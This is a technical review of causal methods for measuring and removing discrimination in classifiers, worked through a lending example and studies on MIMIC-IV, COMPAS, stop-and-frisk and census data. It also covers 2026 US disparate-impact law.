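| Through income | 0.12 | −0.004 | 0.184 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0 | 0.116 | 0.184 | 0.30 |

The error bias is still 0.30 because it depends only on the decisions and the labels, but the cut-off now accounts for only 0.184 of it. Withholding group membership accounts for the rest, because the score no longer reproduces the officers' preference. The amount that thresholding adds therefore depends on both the score and the cut-off, so an auditor who sees only the final decisions cannot calculate it.

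### Intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV

Plecko and Bareinboim apply the decomposition to MIMIC-IV, a collection of health records from a Boston hospital. In their example, clinicians want to keep the riskier half of intensive care patients in the most acute unit. The label is 1 if a patient dies in hospital or stays in intensive care for more than 10 days. The cut-off is the median score, so the system selects a fixed share of patients instead of everyone with a risk above one half.

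The protected attribute is race, and the groups compared are African-American and White patients. The researchers treat sex, age and chronic illness as characteristics that may differ between the groups but that race does not cause. Five other variables, including the admission diagnosis and measures of organ function, may carry an indirect effect of race.

On the direct path, both the label and the margin complement have positive effects. Given the same recorded measurements, African-American patients are less likely to get a place in the acute unit, and thresholding widens the difference. The margin complement's direct effect is large for only a small minority of patients, and the researchers recommend that the hospital examine these patients as a subgroup.

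The paper reports negative indirect and spurious effects and interprets them as raising African-American patients' chances of acute care. By its own definitions, however, negative values mean that these patients' features lower their chances, and it interprets a negative indirect effect that way in a separate analysis of salaries. The direction of these two effects is therefore unclear.

Calling the direct effect discrimination also requires caution. The label is a medical outcome, so the direct effect includes every influence of race on that outcome that the five variables don't capture, possibly including differences in the quality of earlier care. The decomposition can show that thresholding enlarged this difference, but not why the difference existed.

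### Weak and strong business necessity

An effect that the classifier inherits may still be acceptable. Under the concept of business necessity, employment law allows an employer to use a criterion that disadvantages a protected group if the criterion is relevant enough to the job. An earlier paper by Plecko and Bareinboim, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), turns this concept into a causal rule. Group membership may affect the prediction along a causal path only if that path is justified, and the effect must then equal the effect on the true outcome along the same path.

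Because of the margin complement, a score can satisfy this rule while the decisions based on that score violate it. *Mind the Gap* therefore distinguishes two kinds of justification.

| Status of the path | Effect on the score | Effect on the margin complement |
|---|---|---|
| Not justified | 0 | 0 |
| Weak business necessity | Same as on the label | 0 |
| Strong business necessity | Same as on the label | Anything |

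Under strong necessity, the more permissive standard, a bank allowed to consider income may also use a cut-off that amplifies the income gap. Under weak necessity, the bank may pass on the gap already in the labels but may not enlarge or reduce it.

In the lending example, suppose the path through income is justified and the direct path is not. With the score that takes group into account, the path through income passes under strong necessity but fails under weak necessity, because the cut-off adds 0.18. The direct path fails under both, because the score has a direct effect of −0.12 and the margin complement has one of 0.12, even though these cancel and leave the decisions with no direct effect. With the score that ignores group, the direct path passes. The same decisions can therefore pass or fail depending on the underlying score, which applicants may never see.

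Weak necessity is also hard to satisfy with a fixed cut-off, because the contributions of people just above and just below the cut-off would have to balance along the path. Approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score satisfies it on average, but few lenders would want to justify a refusal that depended on a random draw.

### The audit algorithm and COMPAS

Plecko and Bareinboim give an algorithm for checking these requirements. The user supplies the data, the causal graph, the score, the decisions, and a list of justified paths with the strength of each justification. For each path, the algorithm calculates the effects of group membership on the label, the score, the margin complement and the decision. The system fails if any path violates its requirement.

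For justified paths, the printed algorithm mistakenly compares the score with the thresholded decision instead of the label. Equality between the score and the decision would force the margin complement's effect to be 0, and weak and strong necessity would no longer differ. The definitions require a comparison with the label, and the application to COMPAS uses the label.

In that application, an imaginary court has ruled that indirect and spurious effects of race on the prediction of reoffending are justified, but direct effects are not. Investigators then compare the COMPAS score with recorded reoffending:

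- **Spurious path.** The effect on the score does not differ significantly from the effect on reoffending, so it passes.
- **Indirect path.** The effect on the score is smaller than the effect on reoffending. The researchers see no concerning violation, although the definition strictly requires equality.
- **Direct path.** Race has no significant direct effect on reoffending but does have one on the score, which violates the ruling.

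The margin complement contributes substantially on all three paths. Its contribution on the direct path is a second violation. Whether its contributions on the other two paths are also violations depends on whether the necessity is weak or strong, which the imaginary court did not specify. The direct effect again comes mainly from a small minority of individuals.

The paper lists race among the inputs of COMPAS, but the tool does not use it. The direct effect of race on the score therefore probably reflects inputs missing from the public dataset, as in the earlier analysis by Nabi and Shpitser. Using significance tests to check for equality is also a problem, because differences are harder to detect in smaller datasets, so a company with few records will find the audit easier to pass. The 2023 version of the rule avoids this problem by assuming perfectly estimated effects.

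### Disparate-impact law in 2026

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 supports two kinds of claim against an employer. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which Plecko and Bareinboim interpret as a direct effect. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and an employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress codified it in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the doctrine is one of the few checks on automated hiring. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal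 agency that enforces Title VII.

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact doctrine, although Title VII still contains it. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the disparate-impact provisions was unconstitutional. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) lists three limits the opinion would place on such claims: a low bar for business necessity, a robust causation requirement, and a burden on plaintiffs to identify an equally effective alternative practice. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines. The Supreme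 Court was also due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, which could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

A different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers lenders. A federal rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the rule's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

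Where disparate-impact claims remain possible, separating the score from the cut-off could help a plaintiff show which practice caused a disparity. Finding an equally effective alternative would be harder, because the lending classifier already imitates the officers as accurately as its inputs allow, so any different set of decisions would match theirs less often. A plaintiff would do better to dispute the goal of imitating the officers, since a bank's business need is presumably to lend to people who repay.

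### Introduced unfairness

Ashurst and colleagues also compare the label with the prediction, but without dividing the difference into a score and a cut-off. They call what the classifier adds introduced unfairness. Their main measure, introduced total variation, is the size of the gap between groups in the average prediction minus the size of the gap in the average label:

|E(L̂ | c+) − E(L̂ | c-)| − |E(L | c+) − E(L | c-)|,

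where E is the average. The prediction L̂ can be a score or a 0-or-1 decision. The lending decisions have an introduced total variation of 0.30 − 0 = 0.30.

The formula uses absolute values, so its result doesn't depend on which group each gap favours. If officers favoured the protected group by 20 points and a classifier favoured the advantaged group by 20 points, the introduced total variation would be 0, but the error bias would be 0.40.

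In one of their examples, 80% of male applicants have a degree in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and the shares are reversed for women. On a hiring test, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, so the pass rate is 1.2 percentage points higher for men. A model that predicts the probability of passing from the degree has the same gap of 1.2 points. A model that predicts pass or fail passes every mathematician and fails every statistician, which widens the gap to 60 points.

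The difference between these models comes from the training loss. Zero-one loss counts wrong decisions, so a model minimises it by predicting the more common result. A model minimises squared error or cross-entropy by predicting the expected label, here 0.51 or 0.49. Ashurst and colleagues call these losses P-admissible. Applying a cut-off of one half to the model's predictions gives the more common result again, as with zero-one loss.

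The researchers then use the causal graph alone to determine when the most accurate model might have to introduce a gap. For losses in general, this can happen whenever some feature that helps to predict the label is statistically associated with the protected attribute, as is the case in most realistic graphs. For P-admissible losses, it can happen only if the model also does not receive the protected attribute and the attribute contains information about the label that the features do not.

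The second result implies that, under a P-admissible loss, giving the model the protected attribute removes any incentive to introduce a gap. As in Plecko and Bareinboim's theorem, this is because the expected label given group and features, averaged over a group, equals that group's average label.

Fair labels can lead to unfair scores when the model is not given the group, as in this example of a music course. Equal numbers of women and men take the course, and the two groups have equal musical aptitude. The final test is fair, and 95% of high-aptitude and 5% of low-aptitude students pass it. A model has to predict the final result from an initial test, which all high-aptitude men pass but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each sex pass the initial test. Women and men pass the final test equally often, yet the model's average score is 4 points lower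 for women. Thresholding the scores into pass/fail predictions increases the gap to 5 points. If the model is also given each student's sex, it can correct for the biased initial test, and the gap in the scores disappears.

This correction raises the score of women who failed the initial test from 0.10 to 0.14, but it slightly lowers the score of women who passed despite the test's bias, from 0.905 to 0.903. Both scores change because the test is less accurate for women.

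A graph can rule out introduced unfairness but cannot confirm it. Ashurst and colleagues estimated how often it occurs by generating random six-variable models whose graphs met their conditions. Under zero-one loss, 20% of the 1,000 models that met the general condition had introduced total variation above 0.01. Under a P-admissible loss, 16% of the 1,000 models that met the stricter conditions exceeded that threshold. Random models are a poor guide to how common the problem is in banks or hospitals, but they show that judging by the graph alone overstates it.

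Ashurst and colleagues also apply the idea to individual paths. The path-specific introduced effect is the size of group membership's effect on the prediction along chosen paths, minus the size of its effect on the label along the corresponding paths. In their example of résumé scores, where human reviewers favour men directly, a model given only the degree reduces the overall gap by 1.28 points but introduces an effect of 0.72 through the degree. The overall measure shows the reduction but not the new effect. A model can also introduce such an effect when the labels are fair. If the reviewers rewarded coding experience instead of being male, and more men had such experience, a model given only the degree would still score statisticians lower because most of them are women.

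In the lending example, starting from the advantaged group, the introduced effect through income is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, the same as the cut-off's contribution. On the direct path it is 0 − 0.135 = −0.135, a reduction. The margin complement has a positive direct effect here because it accounts for direction, while the introduced effect reflects only that the classifier responds less to group membership than the officers did.

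### Bias in the sample and bias in the label

So far every applicant has had a label. But a bank that trains on repayment knows the outcome only for people to whom it lent, a problem called selective labels. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, showed that prejudice against a group in choosing these people can then make the classifier more favorable to that group, the opposite of what the saying in the title predicts.

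In this example, the protected applicants all have the same recorded features. Half would repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6. Loan officers can tell the two halves apart in an interview, but nothing from the interview enters the records. An unbiased officer lends to anyone whose probability is at least 0.5, which includes all of these applicants. A biased officer requires at least 0.7 from this group and therefore lends only to the half with probability 0.9. What a classifier learns from the records depends on the label it is trained to predict and the applicants in its training sample.

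| Label and training sample | Prediction after unbiased officer | Prediction after biased officer |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, borrowers only | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Approved, all applicants | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Approved and repaid, all applicants | 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the officer's bias raises the classifier's estimate for the protected group, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. In the other two rows, the bias lowers the estimate, which they call bias inheritance. In the last row, treating everyone the officer refused as someone who would not repay turns a biased sample into a biased label.

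The main model concerns police searches. Officers search people whose estimated probability of carrying contraband exceeds a threshold, which is lower for African Americans. The records show whether a search found anything. Among people with the same recorded features, those searched have a higher average risk than the group as a whole, because officers pick out people who look more suspicious in unrecorded ways. Lowering the threshold makes officers less selective and shrinks this difference, which reaches 0 if they search all African Americans. The classifier's predicted risk for African Americans therefore falls or stays the same as officers become more biased against them.

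The proof assumes that officers see more than the records contain, that their prejudice shifts the threshold for selecting someone, and that outcomes are recorded only for the people selected. It also assumes that officers neither plant evidence nor overlook it. Independent random errors in the officers' judgment do not change the direction of the result, under a mild condition on how those errors are distributed. Withholding race from the classifier can change the direction, unless the other features reveal race. Rambachan and Roth also point out that, conversely, if decision-makers gave a group preference, a classifier trained on the outcomes of the people they selected could be less favourable to that group.

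They illustrated the theory with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as information unavailable to the classifier. They used one part of the searches to estimate the risk that each person carried contraband. From the other part, they removed low-risk searches, with different thresholds by race, so that African Americans made up between 80% and 95% of the remaining searches. When the label was whether a search found contraband, and the data included only people who were searched, fewer African Americans fell in the top half of predicted risk as the simulated bias against them grew. More did when the label was whether a person was searched, or when it was 1 for people whose search found contraband and 0 for everyone else.

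The simulation starts from searches that real officers chose to make, so it measures the effect of added bias but not the bias already in the programme. Reversal also does not make a classifier accurate or fair. In the lending illustration, the classifier trained on the biased officer's borrowers predicts that 90% of protected applicants will repay, but only 75% would. A bank that relied on this estimate would lend to more of them and have two and a half times as many defaults as it expected.

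### Three baselines

All three accounts agree that discrimination does not always pass unchanged from the records to the classifier. They also agree that if every applicant has a label and the model knows their group, a score that best estimates the label's probability reproduces the label's disparity, including any prejudice of the people who produced the label. The accounts differ in what they compare the classifier with.

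| Account | Baseline | Added or changed in the lending decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plecko and Bareinboim | The label's causal effects, path by path | 0.12 direct, 0.18 through income |
| Ashurst and colleagues | The size of the gap in the labels | 0.30 overall |
| Rambachan and Roth | A classifier trained on an unbiased decision-maker | 0 |

The 0 in the last row comes from changing the officers' behavior. If they had treated protected applicants as they treated advantaged ones, they would have approved 60% of the protected applicants with a high income and 20% of those with a low income. The most accurate classifier would still have approved exactly the applicants with a high income. The officers' preference for the protected group affected the scores but did not change the decisions, so by this standard the classifier neither inherits nor reverses it.

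Given the causal assumptions, the bank can calculate the baselines of Plecko and Bareinboim and of Ashurst and colleagues from its records. Rambachan and Roth's baseline requires knowing what unbiased officers would have done. In the lending example, this required an assumption about how officers should treat protected applicants. In the stop-and-frisk simulation, the researchers could vary the bias because they had created it.

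## Removing discrimination so that it stays removed in deployment

A bank that wants its classifier to stop discriminating can change the training records, the learning procedure or the finished classifier's decisions. A classifier trained on records without discrimination can still discriminate. The lending records have a total effect of 0, but the classifier trained on them has a total effect of 0.30. Zhang and colleagues found a second way that cleaning the records can fail, which depends on whether the bank changes the labels or the features.

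### Changing labels and changing features

Suppose the bank alters its records D to obtain cleaned records D*, then trains a classifier h* on them. The cleaned records resemble a sample from a different population, with its own causal model M*. A guarantee that the bank derives from these records applies to M*_h*, the model of that population with h* in use. But the bank will use h* on real applicants, and the model of that deployment is M_h*. The guarantee holds for real applicants only if the two models are the same.

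| | Real applicants (M_h*) | M*_h* after changing labels | M*_h* after changing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | C = f_C(U_C) | C = f_C(U_C) | C = f_C(U_C) |
| Income | Z = f_Z(C, U_Z) | Z = f_Z(C, U_Z) | Z = f*_Z(C, U_Z) |
| Decision | L = h*(C, Z) | L = h*(C, Z) | L = h*(C, Z) |

If the bank changes only labels, M* differs from M only in the label equation. Writing h* into the model replaces that equation, so M*_h* and M_h* are identical. If the bank changes incomes, the new income equation f*_Z stays in M*_h*, but real applicants' incomes still follow f_Z, so the bank's guarantee does not cover the people its classifier will be used on.

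The identity for error bias leads to the same conclusion. The discrimination in the cleaned records plus the error bias of h* on those records equals the difference between the groups' predicted approval rates, which depends on each person's group and features but not on the labels. After changing labels, the bank is therefore still measuring how h* treats the people in its original records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that if the bank changes only labels and the sum is at most its chosen limit τ, the discrimination in deployment is probably at most τ + t, where t is the same sampling allowance as before.

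The equality of the two models does not depend on the measure of discrimination, so it also holds for direct and path-specific effects. It fails for two older cleaning methods, reweighting and resampling. These methods keep each individual's features the same but change how common each kind of applicant is within a group, which has the same effect as changing the income equation.

### A repair of income that fails on real applicants

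Suppose the bank repairs the lending records so that 55% of each group has a high income, instead of 70% of the advantaged group and 40% of the protected group. It randomly selects high-income members who make up 15% of the advantaged group and records them as low-income, then does the reverse for 15% of the protected group. It leaves the officers' decisions unchanged.

| Repaired records | Advantaged group (c+) | Protected group (c-) |
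|---|---|---|
| Share with high income | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Approval rate, high income | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Approval rate, low income | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Approval rate, whole group | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The most accurate classifier for the repaired records still approves applicants with a high income and refuses the rest. It approves 55% of each group in those records. The repaired data contain no discrimination, and the error bias is 0 because the classifier's approval rate is 7 percentage points higher than the officers' in each group. But among real applicants with their real incomes, the classifier approves 70% of one group and 40% of the other.

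### Repairing the incoming data too

The bank can repair new applications in the same way before classifying them. The rule would then approve 55% of each group in deployment as well. In causal terms, the repair becomes part of the classifier. If r is the repair, the label's equation in the modified model is L = h*(r(C, Z, U_r)), where U_r is the random choice of whose income to change.

This is what the inventors of the method had in mind. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, repaired numerical features by rank. A person of group c with the value z gets the new value

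z* = F_A⁻¹(F_c(z)),

where F_c(z) is the person's rank within the group, and F_A⁻¹ gives the value at that rank in a distribution midway between the groups. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 and men's 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high within their own sex, so both get 625.

They also repaired the test data, as one of their experiments shows. It used the results of 118 candidates in a promotion exam for firefighters, with a fixed rule that anyone scoring at least 70% passes. This rule is not trained, so a repair could change its decisions only by changing the scores it is given. They also defined the classifier as a function of repaired features in their other experiments.

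Repair reduced performance much more on one dataset than on another. Performance here is 1 minus the average of the error rates for the two labels, so guessing scores 50%. Full repair for sex reduced it from about 74% to 72% on the Adult census data, while full repair for age reduced it from about 72% to 50% on a German credit dataset.

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, adapted the repair to measure an attribute's influence on a model. They remove the traces of the attribute from the model's inputs, run the unchanged model on the altered inputs, and take the drop in accuracy as the measure. Zhang and colleagues cite this version as the one they tested. Their criticism is correct for a bank that trains a classifier on repaired data and then uses it on unrepaired data, but neither of the original papers proposed this.

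Both papers repair incoming data one feature at a time, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee the removal of all influence. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has large savings. In one group the same people have both, while in the other nobody has both. Each feature is already distributed equally across the two groups, so the repair changes nothing, but a classifier that approves only people with both would approve 50% of one group and none of the other.

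The repair also requires each applicant's group as an input. In the lending example, the trained rule doesn't use group membership, but adding the repair makes decisions depend on it. Together, the rule and the repair approve 55% of protected applicants, but would approve only 31% of the same people if the bank treated them as members of the advantaged group.

### The two-phase method

Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure that changes labels first and the classifier second:

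1. Train a classifier on the original records and add the discrimination in the data to the error bias. If the absolute value of the sum is at most τ, stop. Otherwise, change labels until the discrimination in the records is at most τ.
2. Train a new classifier on the relabelled records and calculate the same sum. If it is still too large, adjust the classifier until it meets the limit.

The phases are separate because error bias is specific to each classifier. Each change to the labels produces a new classifier with a new error bias, so tuning both at once would be difficult.

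For the second phase they use an algorithm called RandomFlip, which reverses some of the classifier's decisions at random, with a different probability for each group. It divides whatever the limit leaves after the first phase, σ = τ − |DE_D*|, equally between the groups. Each group's false positives minus false negatives must then lie between −σ/2 and σ/2. If the advantaged group has too many false positives, the algorithm turns each approval in that group into a refusal with a probability p+ in the range

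(FP+ − FN+ − σ/2) / A+ ≤ p+ ≤ (FP+ − FN+) / A+,

where A+ is the share of the group that the classifier approves. For a group with too many false negatives, a matching formula turns refusals into approvals.

In the lending example, the discrimination in the records is 0, so the first phase requires no work if the bank has already found that its classifier fails the test. The classifier approves 70% of the advantaged group, where false positives exceed false negatives by 0.22. To remove the whole excess, the bank reverses 0.22/0.70, or about 31%, of those approvals. The classifier refuses 60% of the protected group, where false negatives exceed false positives by 0.08, so the bank reverses 0.08/0.60, or about 13%, of those refusals. Both approval rates become 48%, the same as under the officers. With a limit of 0.05, the bank would only need to reverse 28% of the approvals and 9% of the refusals,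 which gives approval rates of 50.5% and 45.5%.

### What the random reversals cost

Reversing a decision at random makes it less accurate on average. The officers approved 60% of advantaged applicants with a high income, so a reversed approval agrees with them 40% of the time instead of 60%. Agreement with the officers falls from 66% to 61.6% in the advantaged group and from 72% to 68.8% in the protected group. Some of this loss is harmless if the officers' decisions were unjust, but the reversals are random and not limited to unjust decisions. Some high earners lose loans by chance, and a refused applicant might succeed by applying again.

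RandomFlip also removes the total effect by creating a large direct effect. It approves 48% of protected applicants, but would approve only 27% of the same people if they belonged to the advantaged group. This direct effect of −0.21 is larger in magnitude than the officers' −0.12. Anyone who considers income a proper ground for lending would conclude that the adjusted classifier discriminates against the advantaged group more than the officers did.

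The bank cannot avoid this by withholding group membership. Any rule that ignores group approves some share a of high-income applicants and some share b of low-income applicants, whichever group they belong to. Its total effect is 0.30 × (a − b), which is 0 only if the bank ignores income as well. Even if the bank accepted a total effect of 0.05, the two shares could differ by at most 17 percentage points. More features would give the bank more choice, but it would face the same conflict as long as the features it relies on are less common in one group.

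US law makes explicit adjustments by group risky. Feldman and colleagues discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 Supreme Court case about the firefighters' exam used in their experiment. The city had set aside the results because of their disparate impact on minority candidates, and the Court treated this as disparate treatment of the majority. Feldman and colleagues point out that repairing disparate impact can therefore itself be disparate treatment, and add that rejecting qualified members of the majority because of their group would be too. *Ricci* concerned employment, but lending law also prohibits disparate treatment. Since July 2026 the federal lending regulation no longer covers disparate impact, so a US lender using RandomFlip would take on a legal risk to fix a disparity that the regulation doesn't prohibit.

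Changing labels uses group membership only to prepare the training data, and the finished classifier does not need it as an input. This may be easier to defend than reversing a decision about an individual, but as the lending example shows, it may remove less discrimination.

### The experiment with both phases

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the semi-synthetic census population described earlier, where the discrimination is 0.130. For the first phase, they used massaging, a method from Kamiran and Calders that changes the labels of selected people. They then trained decision trees and applied RandomFlip, with a limit of 0.05. For comparison, they repaired the features instead of changing labels, and again removed the error bias. The table gives the average discrimination in the original population, with standard deviations in brackets.

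| Training records | Both phases | Labels changed, classifier not adjusted | Features repaired, classifier adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.015 (0.032) | 0.068 (0.068) | 0.092 (0.078) |
| 2,000 | 0.016 (0.023) | 0.067 (0.066) | 0.095 (0.040) |
| 10,000 | 0.013 (0.018) | 0.061 (0.057) | 0.107 (0.023) |

In all three cases the discrimination in the cleaned training data averaged 0.004 or less. The middle column therefore demonstrates that a classifier trained on clean data can discriminate, which the lending example only illustrates. Discrimination by trees trained on the original records had averaged between 0.130 and 0.139, so relabelling removed roughly half of it, and RandomFlip removed most of the rest.

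Some classifiers may have exceeded the limit even though the average was 0.015. If the results for 500 records were normally distributed, about 15% of the classifiers would have had discrimination beyond 0.05 in either direction. For 10,000 records, the figure would be about 2%.

In the last column, more data made the results more consistent but no closer to 0. The theory predicts this when the training and deployment populations differ, because a larger sample cannot correct the mismatch. The repair that Feldman and colleagues describe leaves group and label unchanged, so it cannot affect the difference in recorded positive rates. Yet that difference fell from 0.13 to almost 0 here, so the version that Zhang and colleagues ran must have altered more than the features, most likely the labels too.

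The paper concludes that cleaning methods should change only labels, which is stronger than its argument requires. A bank could train on repaired features, run the finished classifier on its original records, and apply RandomFlip to the difference it finds there. The guarantee depends on which records the bank measures the classifier on, and changing only labels is a simple way to make sure they are the right ones. The paper does not report how much the two phases reduce accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether relabelling first is better than adjusting the classifier alone.

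### Removing the effect along chosen paths

The two-phase method targets the total effect. For a bank that accepts some paths and rejects others, Zhang and colleagues had developed a way to clean data by path, in the journal version of their earlier framework. It changes only the probability of a positive label for each combination of the label's causes. Among all the ways to do this, it looks for the one that keeps the joint distribution of the data as close as possible to the original:

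minimise Σ (P′(v) − P(v))², subject to direct and indirect effects of at most τ in both directions.

Here v runs over all combinations of values, P is the original distribution and P′ is the new one. This is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance of a positive label removes every effect. The algorithm then generates new records from P′.

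The researchers applied it to the Adult and Dutch census data with a limit of 0.05. To test its effect on classifiers, they applied it to only the training part of each dataset, trained four kinds of classifier on that part, and measured the effects of sex on the predictions for the remaining people.

| Effect of sex | Original data | Cleaned data | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, direct | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.022 to 0.045 |
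| Adult, through marital status | 0.175 | 0.049 | 0.041 to 0.050 |
| Dutch, direct | 0.220 | 0.049 | 0.059 to 0.103 |
| Dutch, through marital status | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On the Adult data, all four classifiers stayed within the limit, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. On the Dutch data, all four exceeded it, and accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Logistic regression had a direct effect of 0.059 on the Dutch data, and the decision tree, random forest and support vector machine had effects of about 0.10, twice what the cleaned data contained.

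The method changes only the label's mechanism, so a mismatch between populations does not explain the Dutch result. The classifiers themselves must have added the difference, which a cut-off can easily do, as in the hiring example. Suppose that cleaned lending records show approval for 52% of high-income applicants in the advantaged group and 48% in the protected group, with equal rates at low income. The direct effect in the records is 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.016, well within the limit. But the most accurate classifier would approve every high-income applicant in the advantaged group and none in the protected group, which gives a direct effect of 0.40.

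The quadratic programme makes this more likely because it changes the data as little as possible, so it tends to stop at the limit. The Dutch data had a direct effect of 0.049 after cleaning, which left the classifiers almost no room for error. A stricter limit of 0.025 would have reduced the effect to 0.022 but increased the statistical distance from the original data by about 16%. The classifiers would then have more room for error, but their predictions still would not be guaranteed to stay within the limit. A bank can guarantee a direct effect of 0 by withholding sex from the classifier, at the risk of changing the effects along other paths.

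Which labels a method changes also matters. Local massaging, an older method that also changes only labels, raised the effect through marital status in the Adult data from 0.175 to 0.288 and changed the direct effect to −0.142, in favour of women. After feature repair, the effect through marital status returned in the predictions. Feature repair also moved the data almost five times as far from the original as the quadratic programme did.

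### Constraints during training

Instead of cleaning data, a bank can build the limit into the learning procedure. Nabi and Shpitser fit the model that makes the observed data most likely, among those that keep a chosen path-specific effect within set bounds. (Zhang and Bareinboim's procedure for error rates, described earlier, also adds constraints to learning.)

One objection to Zhang and colleagues' path-specific cleaning method is that new cases come from the original, unfair distribution, so a guarantee for the repaired distribution doesn't apply to them. This is right for methods that change features. But Zhang and colleagues' method changes only how labels depend on their causes, so new applicants have the same distribution of groups and features before and after the repair. The guarantee still doesn't cover the classifier's own error, which the Dutch results show is a serious problem.

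Nabi and Shpitser's own approach faces the difficulty they describe, because it may constrain the model of a feature as well as the model of the outcome. They therefore ignore a new person's value for any feature whose model is constrained and average over the values it would take in the fair world, which can discard a lot of information. On the Adult data, they tried to remove the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. Together these effects multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16, and the constraint kept that factor between 0.95 and 1.05. The resulting model predicted income from sex, age and nationality alone, averaging over education, occupation and the other features. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 82% without the constraint.

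On the COMPAS data, constraining only the direct effect of race lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the model lowered it further, to 64.0%. On the Adult data, the reported accuracy after dropping sex was 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin and probably reflects a fault in the fitted model more than the value of knowing a person's sex.

A constraint works only if it limits the right quantity. Zhang and colleagues note that limits on discrimination are usually hard to optimise, so many methods limit a more convenient quantity instead. One such quantity is the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the decision boundary. In the lending example, the score that takes group into account has the same average in both groups, so the covariance is 0 and the constraint is already satisfied, despite the gap in the decisions.

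The effect can also be estimated wrongly. In a simulation by Nabi and Shpitser, the true direct effect was about 3. They used an outcome model of the wrong form to constrain the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5, and that model's estimate fell within this range. An estimator that did not depend on the outcome model still gave an effect of 3.07. Writing the finished classifier into the causal model avoids this mistake, because the bank knows h exactly and needs to estimate only the distribution of the features.

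### When a fair predictor exists

A predictor can always block the forbidden paths by giving everyone the same prediction. It is harder to block them while preserving the effects along allowed paths. In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) worked out when a predictor can do both.

They had protected attributes such as age in mind, which vary continuously, so they measure influence by derivatives. In the simplest case, the direct path from C to L is forbidden and the path from Z to L is allowed. A fair predictor must not respond to C at all, and must respond to Z exactly as the expected label does. Such a predictor exists if and only if

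∂²E(L | c, z) / ∂z ∂c = 0

for all values of c and z, with any other causes of L held fixed. In words, the effect of the feature on the expected label must not depend on the protected attribute.

A predictor that ignores C responds to Z in the same way for every value of C, so it can match the expected label's response to Z only if that response is also the same for every value of C. Conversely, if that response is the same, the expected label is a sum of two functions, g(z) + k(c). For any fixed c₀, the predictor g(z) + k(c₀) then ignores C and responds to Z as the expected label does.

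For attributes with two values, Edström and colleagues recommend differences instead of derivatives. In the lending example, a high income raises the officers' approval rate by 40 percentage points in the advantaged group and 45 in the protected group. No score that ignores group can match both increases, so no fair predictor exists. If the officers had approved 70% of high-income protected applicants instead of 75%, a high income would raise the approval rate by 40 points in both groups. The bank could then score everyone as if they belonged to the advantaged group, with 0.60 for a high income and 0.20 for a low one.

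If group membership is instead simply withheld during training, and the groups are of equal size, a high income adds only 38.8 points to the best score, less than it is worth in either group. High earners are more often members of the advantaged group, whom the officers approved less readily, so part of the effect of group membership is counted as an effect of income. Edström and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation where one protected attribute and two allowed features each had an effect of size 1. When they forced the predictor to ignore the protected attribute, the effects of the two features fell to about 0.5 each.

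To prevent this, they first train a neural network without constraints, then continue training it with penalties for departing from the original network's predictions, for responding to forbidden inputs, and for responding to allowed inputs differently from the original network. In the simulation just described, where a fair predictor exists, stronger penalties improved both kinds of fairness. In another, where the expected outcome was the product of the three inputs, stronger penalties reduced the forbidden effect but did not bring the allowed effects closer to their true values. The researchers call the existence of a fair predictor a strong assumption in practice, and let users choose the penalty weights when it fails.

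Another test of the method used COMPAS data, forbidding direct effects of race, sex and age on predicted reoffending but allowing effects through prior convictions and the severity of the charge. Compared with suppressing the forbidden inputs, the version with a strong penalty on allowed paths preserved the allowed effects much better and was about as accurate, but it blocked the direct effects slightly less well. For race and sex, its derivatives also gave different results from a direct comparison of the two groups. This can happen because a network can be flat at the values 0 and 1 and still give different outputs for them.

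All of this applies to scores rather than decisions. In the COMPAS test, the researchers constrained the network's output before a cut-off turned it into a prediction. If a lender applied a cut-off of 0.50 to the fair scores of 0.60 for high earners and 0.20 for other applicants, it would approve every high earner and no one else. The effect of income would then be 100 percentage points instead of 40. The direct path would stay blocked, but the decisions would no longer preserve the allowed effect.

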